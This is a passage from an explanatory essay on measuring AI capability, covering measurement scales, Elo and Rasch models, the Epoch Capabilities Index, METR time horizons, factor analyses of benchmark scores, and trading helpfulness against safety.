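| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Same or different | Type of architecture |
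| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Order | Rank on a leaderboard |
| Interval | ax + b, with a > 0 | Order and the relative size of differences | An ability estimate with an arbitrary zero |
| Ratio | ax, with a > 0 | All of these, and ratios | Energy use, number of parameters |

On this view, a claim about quantities is meaningful only if it stays true, or stays false, under every permissible change of scale. Suppose the temperature rises from 10 °C to 20 °C. The second number is twice the first, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 50 and 68, so whether it is "twice as warm" depends on the scale. *Measurement and Measurement Theory* makes the same point about yesterday being "n times as warm as today", and adds that science has little use for statements whose truth depends on the choice of scale. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. The rise from 10 °C to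 20 °C is half the rise from 20 °C to 40 °C, in Fahrenheit (18 degrees against 36) as well as in Celsius.

Stevens also drew a rule for statistics from this. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) describes it as the rule that researchers should use only statistics that are invariant to changes between legitimate sets of numbers. They can use the median, or middle value, on an ordinal scale, but the mean requires an interval scale. Stevens was cautious about test scores. His 1959 classification, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores as ordinal and puts standard scores, with a question mark, under interval scales.

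### Why an average can reverse

The trouble with averaging ordinal scores is easy to see in an invented example with two models and two tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean | Mean after squaring each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.325 |

Model A has the higher mean score, but squaring every score puts B ahead. Squaring doesn't change which model did better on either task, because the larger of two positive numbers also has the larger square. If the scores carry information only about order, the squared scores are as good as the originals, so the data give no reason to prefer one average over the other. We can conclude only that A did better on the first task and B on the second. If A had led on both tasks, no rescaling that preserves order could have put B ahead on average. The mean of ordinal scores can therefore settle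 a comparison only when the individual scores already do.

There is no reason to square an accuracy score when it is treated as a count of correct answers, because a count has a true zero and a real unit. If each task has 100 questions, A answered 100 correctly in total and B answered 90. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, accepts that benchmark scores are ratio scales when treated this way. The difficulty begins when people treat the count as an amount of ability. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, for which nearly all the value may lie in improving on 99%, with a system that makes scientific breakthroughs, for which even a low success rate would be transformative. If the tasks in the example were landing an aeroplane in two kinds of weather, A's 50% and B's 10% on the first would be about equally useless, and squaring the scores would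 be a sensible correction, though too small.

Stevens's rule is probably too strict for everyday statistics. Survey researchers routinely average answers on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", though nobody knows whether the steps are equal. Lewis thinks a statistically significant difference in the means is usually good evidence that people agree with one statement more than another, even when the size of the difference, such as 3.3 versus 3.7, means little.

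### Elo ratings and odds

Some AI rankings don't use percentages at all. On Chatbot Arena, a website, users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model for such data in 1952. It gives each competitor i a positive strength πᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is

πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

Bradley–Terry strengths form a ratio scale, provided that the Bradley–Terry model fits the data. An AI model with twice its opponent's strength wins two contests in three, which is odds of 2 to 1. Doubling its strength doubles its odds against every opponent, and a strength of zero would mean losing to all of them.

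Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, are logarithms of these strengths with a convenient unit. Leaving draws aside, a player with rating R_A beats one with rating R_B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning whether the ratings are 200 and 300 or 2,900 and 3,000. Adding 1,000 points to every rating wouldn't change any prediction, so the zero is arbitrary. This makes the scale an interval scale, on which having twice another player's rating doesn't mean a player is twice as good.

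These intervals are real, but they measure chances of winning. Lewis imagines that Alice is 10% more productive than Bob and both apply for jobs. Employers who can detect differences of 1% will hire Alice nearly every time. If employers can detect only differences of 50%, the two will look much alike, and Alice's rating advantage will shrink although neither of them has changed. Her advantage depends both on how far apart the two are and on how sharply the contest separates them. In an extreme case, the best chess engines no longer lose to people, so their odds of winning are practically infinite, though few chess players would call them infinitely better.

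On Chatbot Arena, the users take the place of the employers. Truong and Koyejo (2025) also ask in *AI Measurement Science* what the votes express, since users may prefer an answer because it is accurate, helpful or well written. The model requires that strength can be measured on a single scale. If A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A, no set of strengths can reproduce the results.

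The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch applied the same formula to tests in 1960 by treating each question as an opponent. If θ is a test-taker's ability and β is a question's difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is σ(θ − β), where

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

This is the logistic curve, which rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1. The odds of a correct answer are e^(θ − β). Dividing one test-taker's odds by another's on the same question leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂), because the difficulty cancels out. Any question should therefore give the same comparison, just as any accurate thermometer should show the same temperature difference between two rooms. Under Rasch's model, the number of correct answers also contains all of the test's information about ability, so it doesn't matter which questions were answered correctly.

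Truong and Koyejo argue that researchers who rank models by average accuracy tacitly assume Rasch's model, and that they can check this assumption. For example, Rasch's model implies that success on each question should correlate positively with the total score. They describe a study that used such checks on nine benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. In the best case, human experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid. The faults included wrong answer keys and a scoring rule that rejected "$7.00" where the key had "7".

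### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Rasch's model requires every question to separate strong and weak test-takers equally sharply, and real questions don't. Psychometricians therefore often add a slope for each question. The research organisation Epoch AI does this with whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many of them into one number for each model. It assumes that

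score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. Software finds the values that best fit the whole collection of scores. With a slope of 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty, one that scores 27% is one unit below it, and the two models are three units apart. (The formula also assumes that a single capability lies behind all the scores.)

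Epoch chose the index's zero and unit by convention, and has since changed them. GPT-5's value was once 2.7 and is now 150. This change is harmless, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The relative sizes of the intervals do need defending, because they depend on the logistic curve. On that curve, with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 88% to 95% each count as one unit of capability. If Epoch replaced the curve with a straight line that goes flat at 0% and 100%, the first rise would count for about three times as much as the second.

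Data can sometimes show which curve fits better. Chess statisticians replaced the normal distribution with the logistic because weaker players won more often than the normal distribution predicted. AI benchmarks give less evidence for choosing between curves. Lewis cites a comparison by Epoch's own researchers in which the logistic curve and the clipped straight line fitted about equally well, with R² values of 0.8641 and 0.8683.

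The choice between these two curves makes little difference overall. Lewis finds that the index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, and is more troubled by the assumption that one curve fits every benchmark. Epoch allows the curve to shift and stretch, but the curves for a benchmark of chess puzzles and one of programming problems must otherwise have the same shape. Without that assumption, the index becomes an ordinal scale, because any transformation of the capability values that preserves their order can fit the data if each benchmark's curve changes to match.

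An index built from benchmarks could keep rising in a straight line even if AI progress were slowing. This could happen if each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, so that a smaller improvement produced the same rise in score. The shared curve allows Epoch's software to distinguish this case from steady progress.

Something similar may have happened in 2024, when the index began to rise faster. AI companies were introducing models that reason at length before they answer, and researchers were publishing many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes averaging about 1.5 times those of earlier ones, so the acceleration could partly reflect the change of tests. This evidence is suggestive at best because, as Lewis acknowledges, the newer benchmarks may simply have steeper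 slopes that the index correctly allows for. The index also covers only about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have taken fewer than half of the tests.

In an earlier version of the index, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was about twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Many users had the opposite impression. Epoch's researchers suggested that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the progress less noticeable, or that they had too little data on the older models. Lewis thinks the intervals come largely from the modelling assumptions, so nobody should have expected them to match people's impressions.

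### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that needs no convention of this kind. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then sees which tasks a model can do. If t is the human time for a task, METR estimates the model's time horizon h from

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t)).

When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore completes about half of the tasks that take people two hours. Minutes form a ratio scale. METR also measures each task's difficulty directly, whereas Epoch has to infer it from the scores.

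The unit doesn't transfer easily to capability, though. Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, Opus 4.6 would have added more capability than all previous work on AI. The same is true of any quantity that doubles at a steady rate, since each doubling adds as much as everything before it. Lewis concedes that the example may be a "cheap shot", because the estimates are very uncertain at that length, and because the gain on the horizon for 80% success is only about 40% of everything that came before.

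Lewis suggests that the exponential growth comes from how people work. Psychologists find that the times people take on tasks vary roughly by multiples, and in a common model, completion time grows exponentially with the gap between a task's difficulty and a person's ability. A steady gain in an AI model's ability would then produce exponential growth in its horizon. It also follows that a task's length depends on who does it. METR's engineers completed tasks from the maintenance of METR's own code about ten times faster than the outside experts METR had hired to provide baseline times.

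The estimate can also fall when a model becomes more reliable, which a measure of capability shouldn't do. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes in the data lowers its 50% horizon by about a quarter. Without those failures, the fitted curve is steeper and crosses the 50% line at a shorter task length. Lewis traces this to METR's use of two collections of tasks, one of very short actions and one of longer projects, which a single slope may not fit well.

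### Straight lines and exponential curves

The formulas for the Epoch index and METR's horizon show that the two measures have much the same content, although people cite their graphs for very different views of AI progress. The Epoch index has risen in nearly a straight line, while METR's horizon has curved upward. But METR's formula contains log h, the logarithm of the horizon, where Epoch's contains C, and Lewis reports that log h correlates fairly well with the Epoch index. On METR's tasks, each doubling of a model's horizon corresponds to a rise of about 6 percentage points in the share of tasks it completes.

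Rescaling can therefore give either graph the shape of the other. Plotting the logarithm of the horizon gives a nearly straight line, and raising a constant to the power of the Epoch index gives an exponential curve. The same is true of Elo ratings, because a model that gains 400 points a year multiplies its odds of winning by ten each year. "AI is improving exponentially" is thus a definite claim about minutes or odds, but not yet about capability.

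### Michell's objection

Lewis applies to AI a challenge that the psychologist Joel Michell has long made to psychometrics. Michell argues that psychologists assume, without testing it, that attributes such as intelligence are quantities. People can have more or less of an attribute even if the differences between them have no definite size, so whether an attribute is quantitative is an empirical question. Fitting a logistic model doesn't answer it, because the model already represents ability as a quantity.

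Michell also points out that these models, oddly, lose their information about intervals as the questions become more precise. If every question had a sharp threshold, so that all test-takers above it succeeded and all those below it failed, the results would put the test-takers in a perfect order but wouldn't fix the distances between them. The intervals in Rasch's model exist only because people whose ability is near a question's difficulty sometimes get it right and sometimes wrong. Lewis replies that a probability of success carries more information than a pass or fail, so sharp thresholds may not be better measurement. That reply works if the variation comes from the ability itself and doesn't merely reflect error. Truong and Koyejo note that language models, unlike people, often give the same answer every time when the randomness in their output is switched off.

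Michell (2020) rejects the representational theory as well, on the basis of a realist philosophy of number. Realists of this kind hold that numerical relations such as ratios exist in the world and that people discover them by measuring. But an evaluator who agreed with Michell would still have to show that capability has such ratios.

### A test that uses only order

A way to test whether an attribute is quantitative has existed since 1964, when Luce and John Tukey published their theory of conjoint measurement. It applies when two attributes jointly affect a result, as a model's ability and a task's ease affect its score, and it uses only the order of the results. Consider some invented scores:

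| | Hard tasks | Medium tasks | Easy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Middle model | 25% | 40% | 65% |
| Strong model | 50% | 70% | 80% |

Better models do better on every kind of task, and every model does better on easier tasks. The middle model scores higher on hard tasks (25%) than the weak model does on medium ones (20%), so the step from weak to middle more than makes up for the step from medium tasks to hard ones. Likewise, the strong model scores higher on medium tasks (70%) than the middle model does on easy ones (65%), so the step from middle to strong more than makes up for the step from easy tasks to medium ones. If ability and ease were quantities that simply add together, the strong model would have to do better on hard tasks than the weak model does on easy ones, but it does worse (50% against 60%).

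No choice of numbers for ability and ease can reproduce this table by addition. Squaring the scores wouldn't help, because the argument depends only on which of two scores is higher. The table violates a condition that measurement theorists call double cancellation. Luce and Tukey proved that if results satisfy this condition and some others, then numbers that reproduce them by addition exist and form interval scales. Conjoint measurement can therefore justify a numerical scale for ability, as joining rods end to end justifies one for length.

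Benchmarks whose tasks have different slopes fail a simpler condition, that tasks must have the same order of difficulty for every model. When a steep curve crosses a shallow one, the task with the steep curve is harder for weaker models and the other task is harder for stronger models.

Evaluators could look for a set of benchmarks with equal slopes and run Luce and Tukey's test on it. Scores are noisy, so they would need enough data to tell a real violation from chance. They would also need fresh data, because benchmarks chosen for their good fit will pass on the data used to choose them. Lewis thinks this might be possible, but that success would give evaluators "the right ruler for the wrong thing", since its units would describe how well models answer the benchmark questions.

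Psychometricians disagree about what to do with questions that don't fit their measurement model. As Truong and Koyejo explain, followers of Rasch discard these questions on the grounds that they measure something else. Opponents of this approach keep the questions and use a more complicated model, because discarding questions also discards information. Discarding them could be a serious problem in AI evaluation, because the tasks that fit badly may include the ones that matter most to users.

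Perrier's paper proposes ways to bring this kind of theory into AI evaluation. One is for evaluators to state four things with each measurement claim: the systems and relations they observed, the numbers they used, the rule that connects the two, and the changes to the numbers that would preserve the information. This would be a useful discipline. For example, an evaluator who reported a GLUE average but claimed only to have ordered the models on each task would have to list squaring as a permissible change, and could then no longer defend the average.

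Perrier would use different methods for different parts of an AI system, such as physical standards for energy use and psychometric methods for behaviour. Perrier also suggests conjoint measurement for trade-offs between performance and efficiency. The paper is an outline and proves no representation theorem for capability. Perrier accepts that no single scale may exist, because one system can be better at some tasks and worse at others. Still, the programme's working hypothesis is that AI systems have stable underlying attributes, and Perrier treats the success of a measurement model as evidence for them. Michell would presumably first ask for a test of whether those attributes are quantitative.

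### Order, real units and the history of temperature

Many decisions don't need an interval scale. A company that wants the best coding model needs to know which one ranks first, and a regulator may need to know only whether a model can do some dangerous task. Lizka Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, recommends tracking milestones of this sort. A jump of 20 percentage points on a set of 300 mathematics problems might reflect a broad improvement or one new skill that lets the model solve 60 similar problems, and finding out which requires looking at the problems.

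People can often compare the sizes of differences too, without putting numbers on them. Lewis observes that the United States is less democratic than Iceland and more democratic than North Korea, and that the gap with North Korea is plainly larger. Similarly, someone can sensibly call one model release a bigger advance than another without being able to say it was 2.3 times as big.

Time and odds also have real units, so someone whose question is about time or odds doesn't have this measurement problem. If a company wants to know how often users will prefer its new model, a Bradley–Terry strength gives the answer. Vaintrob is more comfortable with time horizons than with most benchmark scores for a similar reason. The problem returns when the question is about something else, such as productivity. Nobody could have worked out the recent change in measured productivity from the rise in time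 horizons. Lewis notes that horizons rose from about one hour to about five over 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of software engineers first found that AI made them roughly 20% less productive and later found, with many caveats, that it made them 20% more productive.

The history of temperature is the best reason to expect something better. Early scientists couldn't check whether mercury expands evenly as it gets warmer, because they would have needed a thermometer they already trusted. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists solved this problem. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type, reasoning that if they gave different readings of the same temperature, that type could not be giving the true temperature. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass failed this test, and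 air thermometers did much better. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines, which scientists had built using imperfect thermometers, to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. Scientists used the theory to correct their thermometers.

Chang's history belongs to a wave of scholarship that *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) describes as emphasising the history of measurement and its relationship with theoretical modelling. If that history is a guide, Epoch and METR don't have to prove that their intervals are right before they use them.

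Lewis hopes that AI measurement will develop in this way but doubts it. One reason is that different thermometers gave only slightly different readings, whereas some AI measures show linear progress and others exponential progress. This contrast seems overstated, because the Epoch index roughly matches the logarithm of METR's horizon. Lewis's more serious doubt is that AI has few fixed points comparable to the freezing and boiling points of water, and people design new benchmarks to separate the models that exist at the time.

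Regnault's method could still help. Researchers could split the benchmarks in the Epoch index into two groups, calculate an index from each, and check whether the two indexes match in the relative distances between models as well as in their order. If the distances differed by more than chance would explain, at most one of the indexes could be an interval scale of general capability.

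## Whether one dimension can describe AI capability

The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that a single capability underlies all of a model's scores. Researchers can partly test this assumption by checking whether the models that do well on coding also do well on law, history and mathematics. If they do, anyone who knows a model's average can guess its four separate scores fairly well. If the four scores are unrelated, two models with the same average may have very different scores in each subject.

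Psychologists have studied the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He attributed this to a general factor, a single underlying variable that affects performance on every test. Psychologists look for such variables using factor analysis, which several teams have now applied to AI models.

### How factor analysis works

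The researcher starts with a table that has a row for each AI model and a column for each test, and calculates the correlation between every pair of columns. Suppose three tests give these correlations:

| | Coding | Law | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Law | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 |
| History | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 |

The next step is to look for a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that could produce these correlations. With one factor, the method assumes that

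x = λf + e,

where x is a model's score on a test (rescaled so that all tests have the same mean and spread), f is the model's level on the factor, λ is the test's loading on the factor, and e is everything peculiar to that test, including luck. It follows that the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for coding, 0.8 for law and 0.7 for history reproduce the table exactly, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The square of a loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for coding and 49% for history.

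With three tests, a single factor has three loadings, which can easily reproduce the three correlations between the tests. Twelve tests have 66 correlations, and twelve loadings will match them only if the scores follow a one-factor pattern. If the scores don't, the researcher can add more factors, each with its own loadings.

How many factors to keep is partly a matter of judgment. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much variance it accounts for. The eigenvalues add up to the number of tests, so a factor with an eigenvalue of 1 accounts for as much variance as one test. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding eigenvalue in nearly all random datasets of the same size, because chance alone produces some correlation.

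### The general factor in AI scores

Burnell and colleagues made the first such analysis of language models in 2023, using the results of 29 models on HELM. According to Kearns's (2025) master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, they found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension was the largest, accounting for 33% of the variance that the tests shared. The factors were moderately correlated, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly, as the team had expected with so few AI models.

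Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used much more data. They took 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and discarded those that looked like variants of one another, which left 591. Scores on the 12 tests all correlated positively with one another, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with the 0.45 to 0.50 usually found in people. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in the models' scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

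But Ilić and Gignac did not find the structure they had predicted. They had sorted the tests into four abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory (fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge), but this model produced negative variances, which are impossible. A single factor didn't fit well either. They settled on a general factor plus a smaller one that combines reading with specialised knowledge. Because they adjusted this solution until it fitted the data, it needs to be confirmed on other data.

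The tests were also rather similar. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, and all but one were multiple-choice. Ilić and Gignac accept that this similarity may have inflated the general factor. They add that AI tests are longer and more reliable than tests for humans, which also raises correlations, although the average correlation among their six shortest tests was still 0.63. They leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what the models learned in training.

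### Model size

Kearns suspects that the general factor mostly reflects model size. Larger language models do better on nearly everything, and human testing has no equivalent. To check, Kearns took the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, which include detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects that people swap. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. For each task, Kearns then fitted the curve that best predicts a model's score from its number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) and measured how far each model scored above or below it. The average correlation between these differences was 0.48.

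Model size therefore explains some of the correlation between scores on different tasks, but not most of it. Models that do unusually well for their size on one task also tend to do so on others, and this correlation is about as strong as the one between people's scores on different tests.

Kearns also ran a factor analysis. Parallel analysis suggested five factors, and the largest accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. This figure depends on how many factors the researcher extracts, since a single factor would account for 100% by definition. Model size accounted for 47% of the variation in the largest factor. Kearns then fitted a statistical model that includes model size as an influence on capabilities. It also adjusts each score for guessing and converts it to the logarithm of its odds. The dominant factor disappeared in this version, and the three largest factors accounted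 for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion produced by scale.

The thesis's results don't support this reading very well. Kearns also tried a version that converts the scores to log odds but leaves size out, and its three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, so the conversion alone split the dominant factor. Even if size explained the whole factor, general ability could still be real, because size may make models generally more able, just as larger engines tend to be more powerful.

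The smaller factors make some intuitive sense. One is associated with counting and simple parsing, another with sarcasm and common-sense judgments of cause, and the last, which appears mostly in the largest models, with tasks that take several steps. Kearns used such factors to predict scores on tasks left out of the analysis, and compared the results with those of a simpler method that doesn't account for the peculiarities of each test. The factors did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

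Maimon and colleagues (2026) found more factors still, identifying eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, notes that they chose this number using Kaiser's rule and a threshold for the total variance explained, and argues that the number of factors depends on such rules as much as on the data. A broader set of benchmarks can also reveal more factors.

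### Four hypotheses about economic benchmarks

Zhu's study concerns economic benchmarks, whose tasks resemble paid work. GDPval, for example, compares the quality of models' answers to professional assignments, and τ³-Banking requires a model to carry out multi-step banking procedures. A company that buys a model for such work needs to know whether these benchmarks measure anything that academic tests do not.

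The data come from a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, which tests all models under the same conditions. In July 2026 it had usable results for 421 configurations on 12 benchmarks, four of them economic. A configuration is one model at one setting of reasoning effort. Few configurations had scores on the newer economic benchmarks, so the main analyses use only the 96 with complete results. Zhu stated four hypotheses in advance, one of them in two parts.

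| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of shared variance | 74.5% | Yes |
| The dominant factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of it | 50.5% | Yes |
| Removing the effect of date shrinks the factor's share | By at least 15 points | 14.9 points | No |
| Economic benchmarks form a factor of their own | Parallel analysis keeps such a factor | It keeps only one factor in all | No |
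| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | The interval for the gain excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | Gain of 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055) | Yes, with linear methods |

One factor clearly dominates. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a possible 12. The second was 0.91, below both Kaiser's cutoff of 1 and the 1.57 threshold from parallel analysis. When Zhu converted the accuracy scores to log odds, the dominant factor's share rose to 91.8%. A similar conversion had split the dominant factor in Kearns's data. The two calculations differ in other ways, but the contrasting results are a reason not to read much into the exact percentages.

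Zhu reports the 14.9-point drop as a failure, which is scrupulous, though with 96 configurations the true figure could lie anywhere from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. The threshold itself came from a misunderstanding. Zhu had taken Kearns's fall from 72% to 41% for the effect of adjusting for size, and says so in the paper. (Zhu's computer files show that the plan existed 59 minutes before the data were captured, but Zhu deposited it publicly only afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than an advance registration.)

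Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks. One set of predictions used only a model's average score on the eleven, and the other used its levels on three factors. Zhu fitted both with ridge regression, a linear method that discourages extreme weights, and checked them on configurations not used in the fitting. The average explained 77% of the variation in economic scores, and the factors raised this to 81%. This gain is a reduction of 0.037 in the average squared error, in units where the variance of each benchmark is 1.

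This result is compatible with the finding that there is only one factor. Parallel analysis keeps a dimension only if it accounts for a lot of variance, especially when the sample is small. A dimension that accounts for less can still improve predictions.

The gain is fragile, though. When Zhu repeated the comparison with random forests and gradient boosting, which predict by combining many decision trees, the factors did worse than the average by 0.23 and 0.18. Zhu correctly notes that the tree methods fit these data less well to begin with, but the reversal is several times as large as the gain. The comparison also doesn't rule out a single index, because a plain average counts all eleven benchmarks equally, and an index with better weights might have done as well as three factors. Zhu did try the first factor alone, but it explained only 11% of the variation. That is odd for a factor that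 supposedly dominates the scores, and it makes the factor a poor substitute for a better-weighted index.

The gain also does not show that economic benchmarks are special. With ridge regression, the factors improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks by slightly more (0.048 on average). When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three and a benchmark closely related to one of the four remained available. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four at once would have been a sharper test.

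### Training every model before the test

Benchmarks may also disagree because developers prepare their models for different tasks, so two equally capable models can get different scores on the same test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this preparation "training on the test task". A developer can do it without cheating, for example by including many school maths exercises in the training data but none of the test's own questions. They argue that one family of models may seem better than another only because it was trained more on the test task, and propose fine-tuning all the models on the same relevant data before comparing them.

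Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt applied this idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026). They gave every model the same training for each benchmark before testing it on that benchmark. The rankings from different benchmarks then agreed much more closely. According to a summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes, average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.76 on a scale called Kendall's τ. This means that, on average, two benchmarks put about 88% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 76% without the extra training.

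Zhang and colleagues also report that the table of scores became "essentially rank one". In a rank-one table, every entry is the product of one number for its row and another for its column. One number per model would be enough to reconstruct nearly all the scores.

A later method gives similar results without any training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) adapted models to each benchmark by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This made the models' rankings on two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, much more similar. Two maths tests should rank models similarly, so this is good evidence that unequal preparation had been distorting the comparison, but not that maths and law depend on the same ability.

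Hardt's group provides the best evidence that AI models differ mainly along one dimension. But that dimension is what Zhang and colleagues call a model's potential, meaning how well it performs after extra training, and most people use a model as its developer released it. If one model has been trained more on legal work than another, it is more useful to a law firm, even if extra training could remove the difference. Zhang and colleagues accept that ordinary testing is still useful for judging models that are ready for use.

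### Why a general factor need not be one ability

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear even when no general ability exists. Suppose that models have 1,000 small, unrelated abilities, all of which vary equally from model to model. Each test uses a random selection of these abilities, and a model's score is the sum of its levels on them. The coding test uses 810, the law test 640 and the history test 490. The scores correlate only because the tests have some abilities in common. Coding and law will share about 518, which is 81% of 640, and the correlation between them will be about

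518 / √(810 × 640) = 0.72.

The same calculation gives 0.63 for coding and history and 0.56 for law and history. These are exactly the correlations that a single factor with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 produced earlier. They match because, if two tests use fractions p₁ and p₂ of the abilities, the expected correlation is √p₁ × √p₂, which is a product of one number for each test, as in factor analysis. With so many small abilities, someone who has only the correlations can hardly tell the two explanations apart.

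Thomson's account seems at least as plausible for language models as for people. Training on vast amounts of text presumably improves thousands of separate skills, from spelling to contract law, and most benchmarks test many of them at once.

Scores on different tests can also correlate because of a shared cause. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Newer AI models are better at both coding and law, and Zhu points out that strong correlations are as consistent with several capabilities improving together over time as with a single capability. Adjusting for release date doesn't settle the matter, because it could also remove the effect of a real general ability that has grown over time. Test format can be a shared cause too. Desai and colleagues found that sharing a scoring format increased agreement between benchmarks more than sharing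 a subject did, and a model that handles multiple-choice questions well would have had an advantage on 11 of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests.

Experiments could distinguish these explanations better than more correlations could. If one ability underlies all the scores, anything that raises it should raise every score in proportion to that score's loading. On Thomson's account, training that improves a few hundred small abilities should mainly help the tests that use them. Even a clear result in favour of one ability would not settle Michell's question of whether that ability is a quantity.

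### When an average is enough

Critics are right that two models with opposite strengths can get the same average, but the correlations between benchmarks show that such pairs are less common than the objection suggests. A plain average of other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in scores on tests of professional work, and it will rarely mislead someone comparing a large new model with a small old one.

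Comparisons between models with similar scores are much less reliable. If scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.73 means that two models picked at random will swap places from one test to another about a quarter of the time. Buyers usually compare recent models with similar averages, and these will swap places more often. Zhu notes that a leaderboard covering many months ranks models largely on a dimension that tracks their release dates, which doesn't much help someone choosing among this month's models.

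The choice of questions can also change a model's rank. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) assembled test sets in several ways that gave different mixtures of subjects, then compared each model's ranks under every pair of methods. The ranks differed significantly in 53.3% of the comparisons in English and 54.4% in Korean. Individual models could move up or down, and the recommended model could change, even when the leaderboard's overall order stayed much the same.

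All of these studies concern capability. Kearns notes that BIG-Bench Hard contains nothing on safety, and the safety benchmarks that Desai and colleagues examined often failed to agree even when they shared a label. The general factor therefore does not support an index that adds safety scores to capability scores, and anyone who builds one has to decide how much capability should make up for a loss of safety.

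## Combining several qualities in one number

Some comparisons don't require weighing safety against other qualities. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every quality that matters and better on at least one. A model that scores 80 for helpfulness and 70 for safety dominates one that scores 75 and 70, so a buyer who cares only about those two qualities has no reason to choose the second.

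Dominance doesn't help with these three invented models:

| Model | Helpfulness | Safety | Average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| B | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| C | 50 | 90 | 70 | 50 |

A buyer needs a rule for trading one quality against the other, and the usual rule is a weighted average. If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, A scores 50 + 40w, B scores 68, and C scores 90 − 40w. A scores at least 70 when w is ½ or more, and C scores at least 70 when w is ½ or less, so no weighted average puts B first. Ranking models by the lower of their two scores does put B first, as does the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two scores multiplied together (68 for B and about 67 for A and C).

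On a graph of the two scores, the line from A to C passes through (70, 70), and B lies just below the line. A weighted average never ranks a point in that position first, even if no other point dominates it.

B is the wrong choice if only average scores matter. A company could send half of its requests to A and half to C, and the averages would be 70 for helpfulness and 70 for safety, both better than B's scores. But half of the requests would then go to a model that scores 50 for safety, so the mixture is worse than B if every user should have a reasonably safe model.

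Another common rule sets a minimum score. A buyer who requires a safety score of at least 60 and then takes the most helpful model gets B. The same buyer would get C with a minimum of 80 and A with a minimum of 50.

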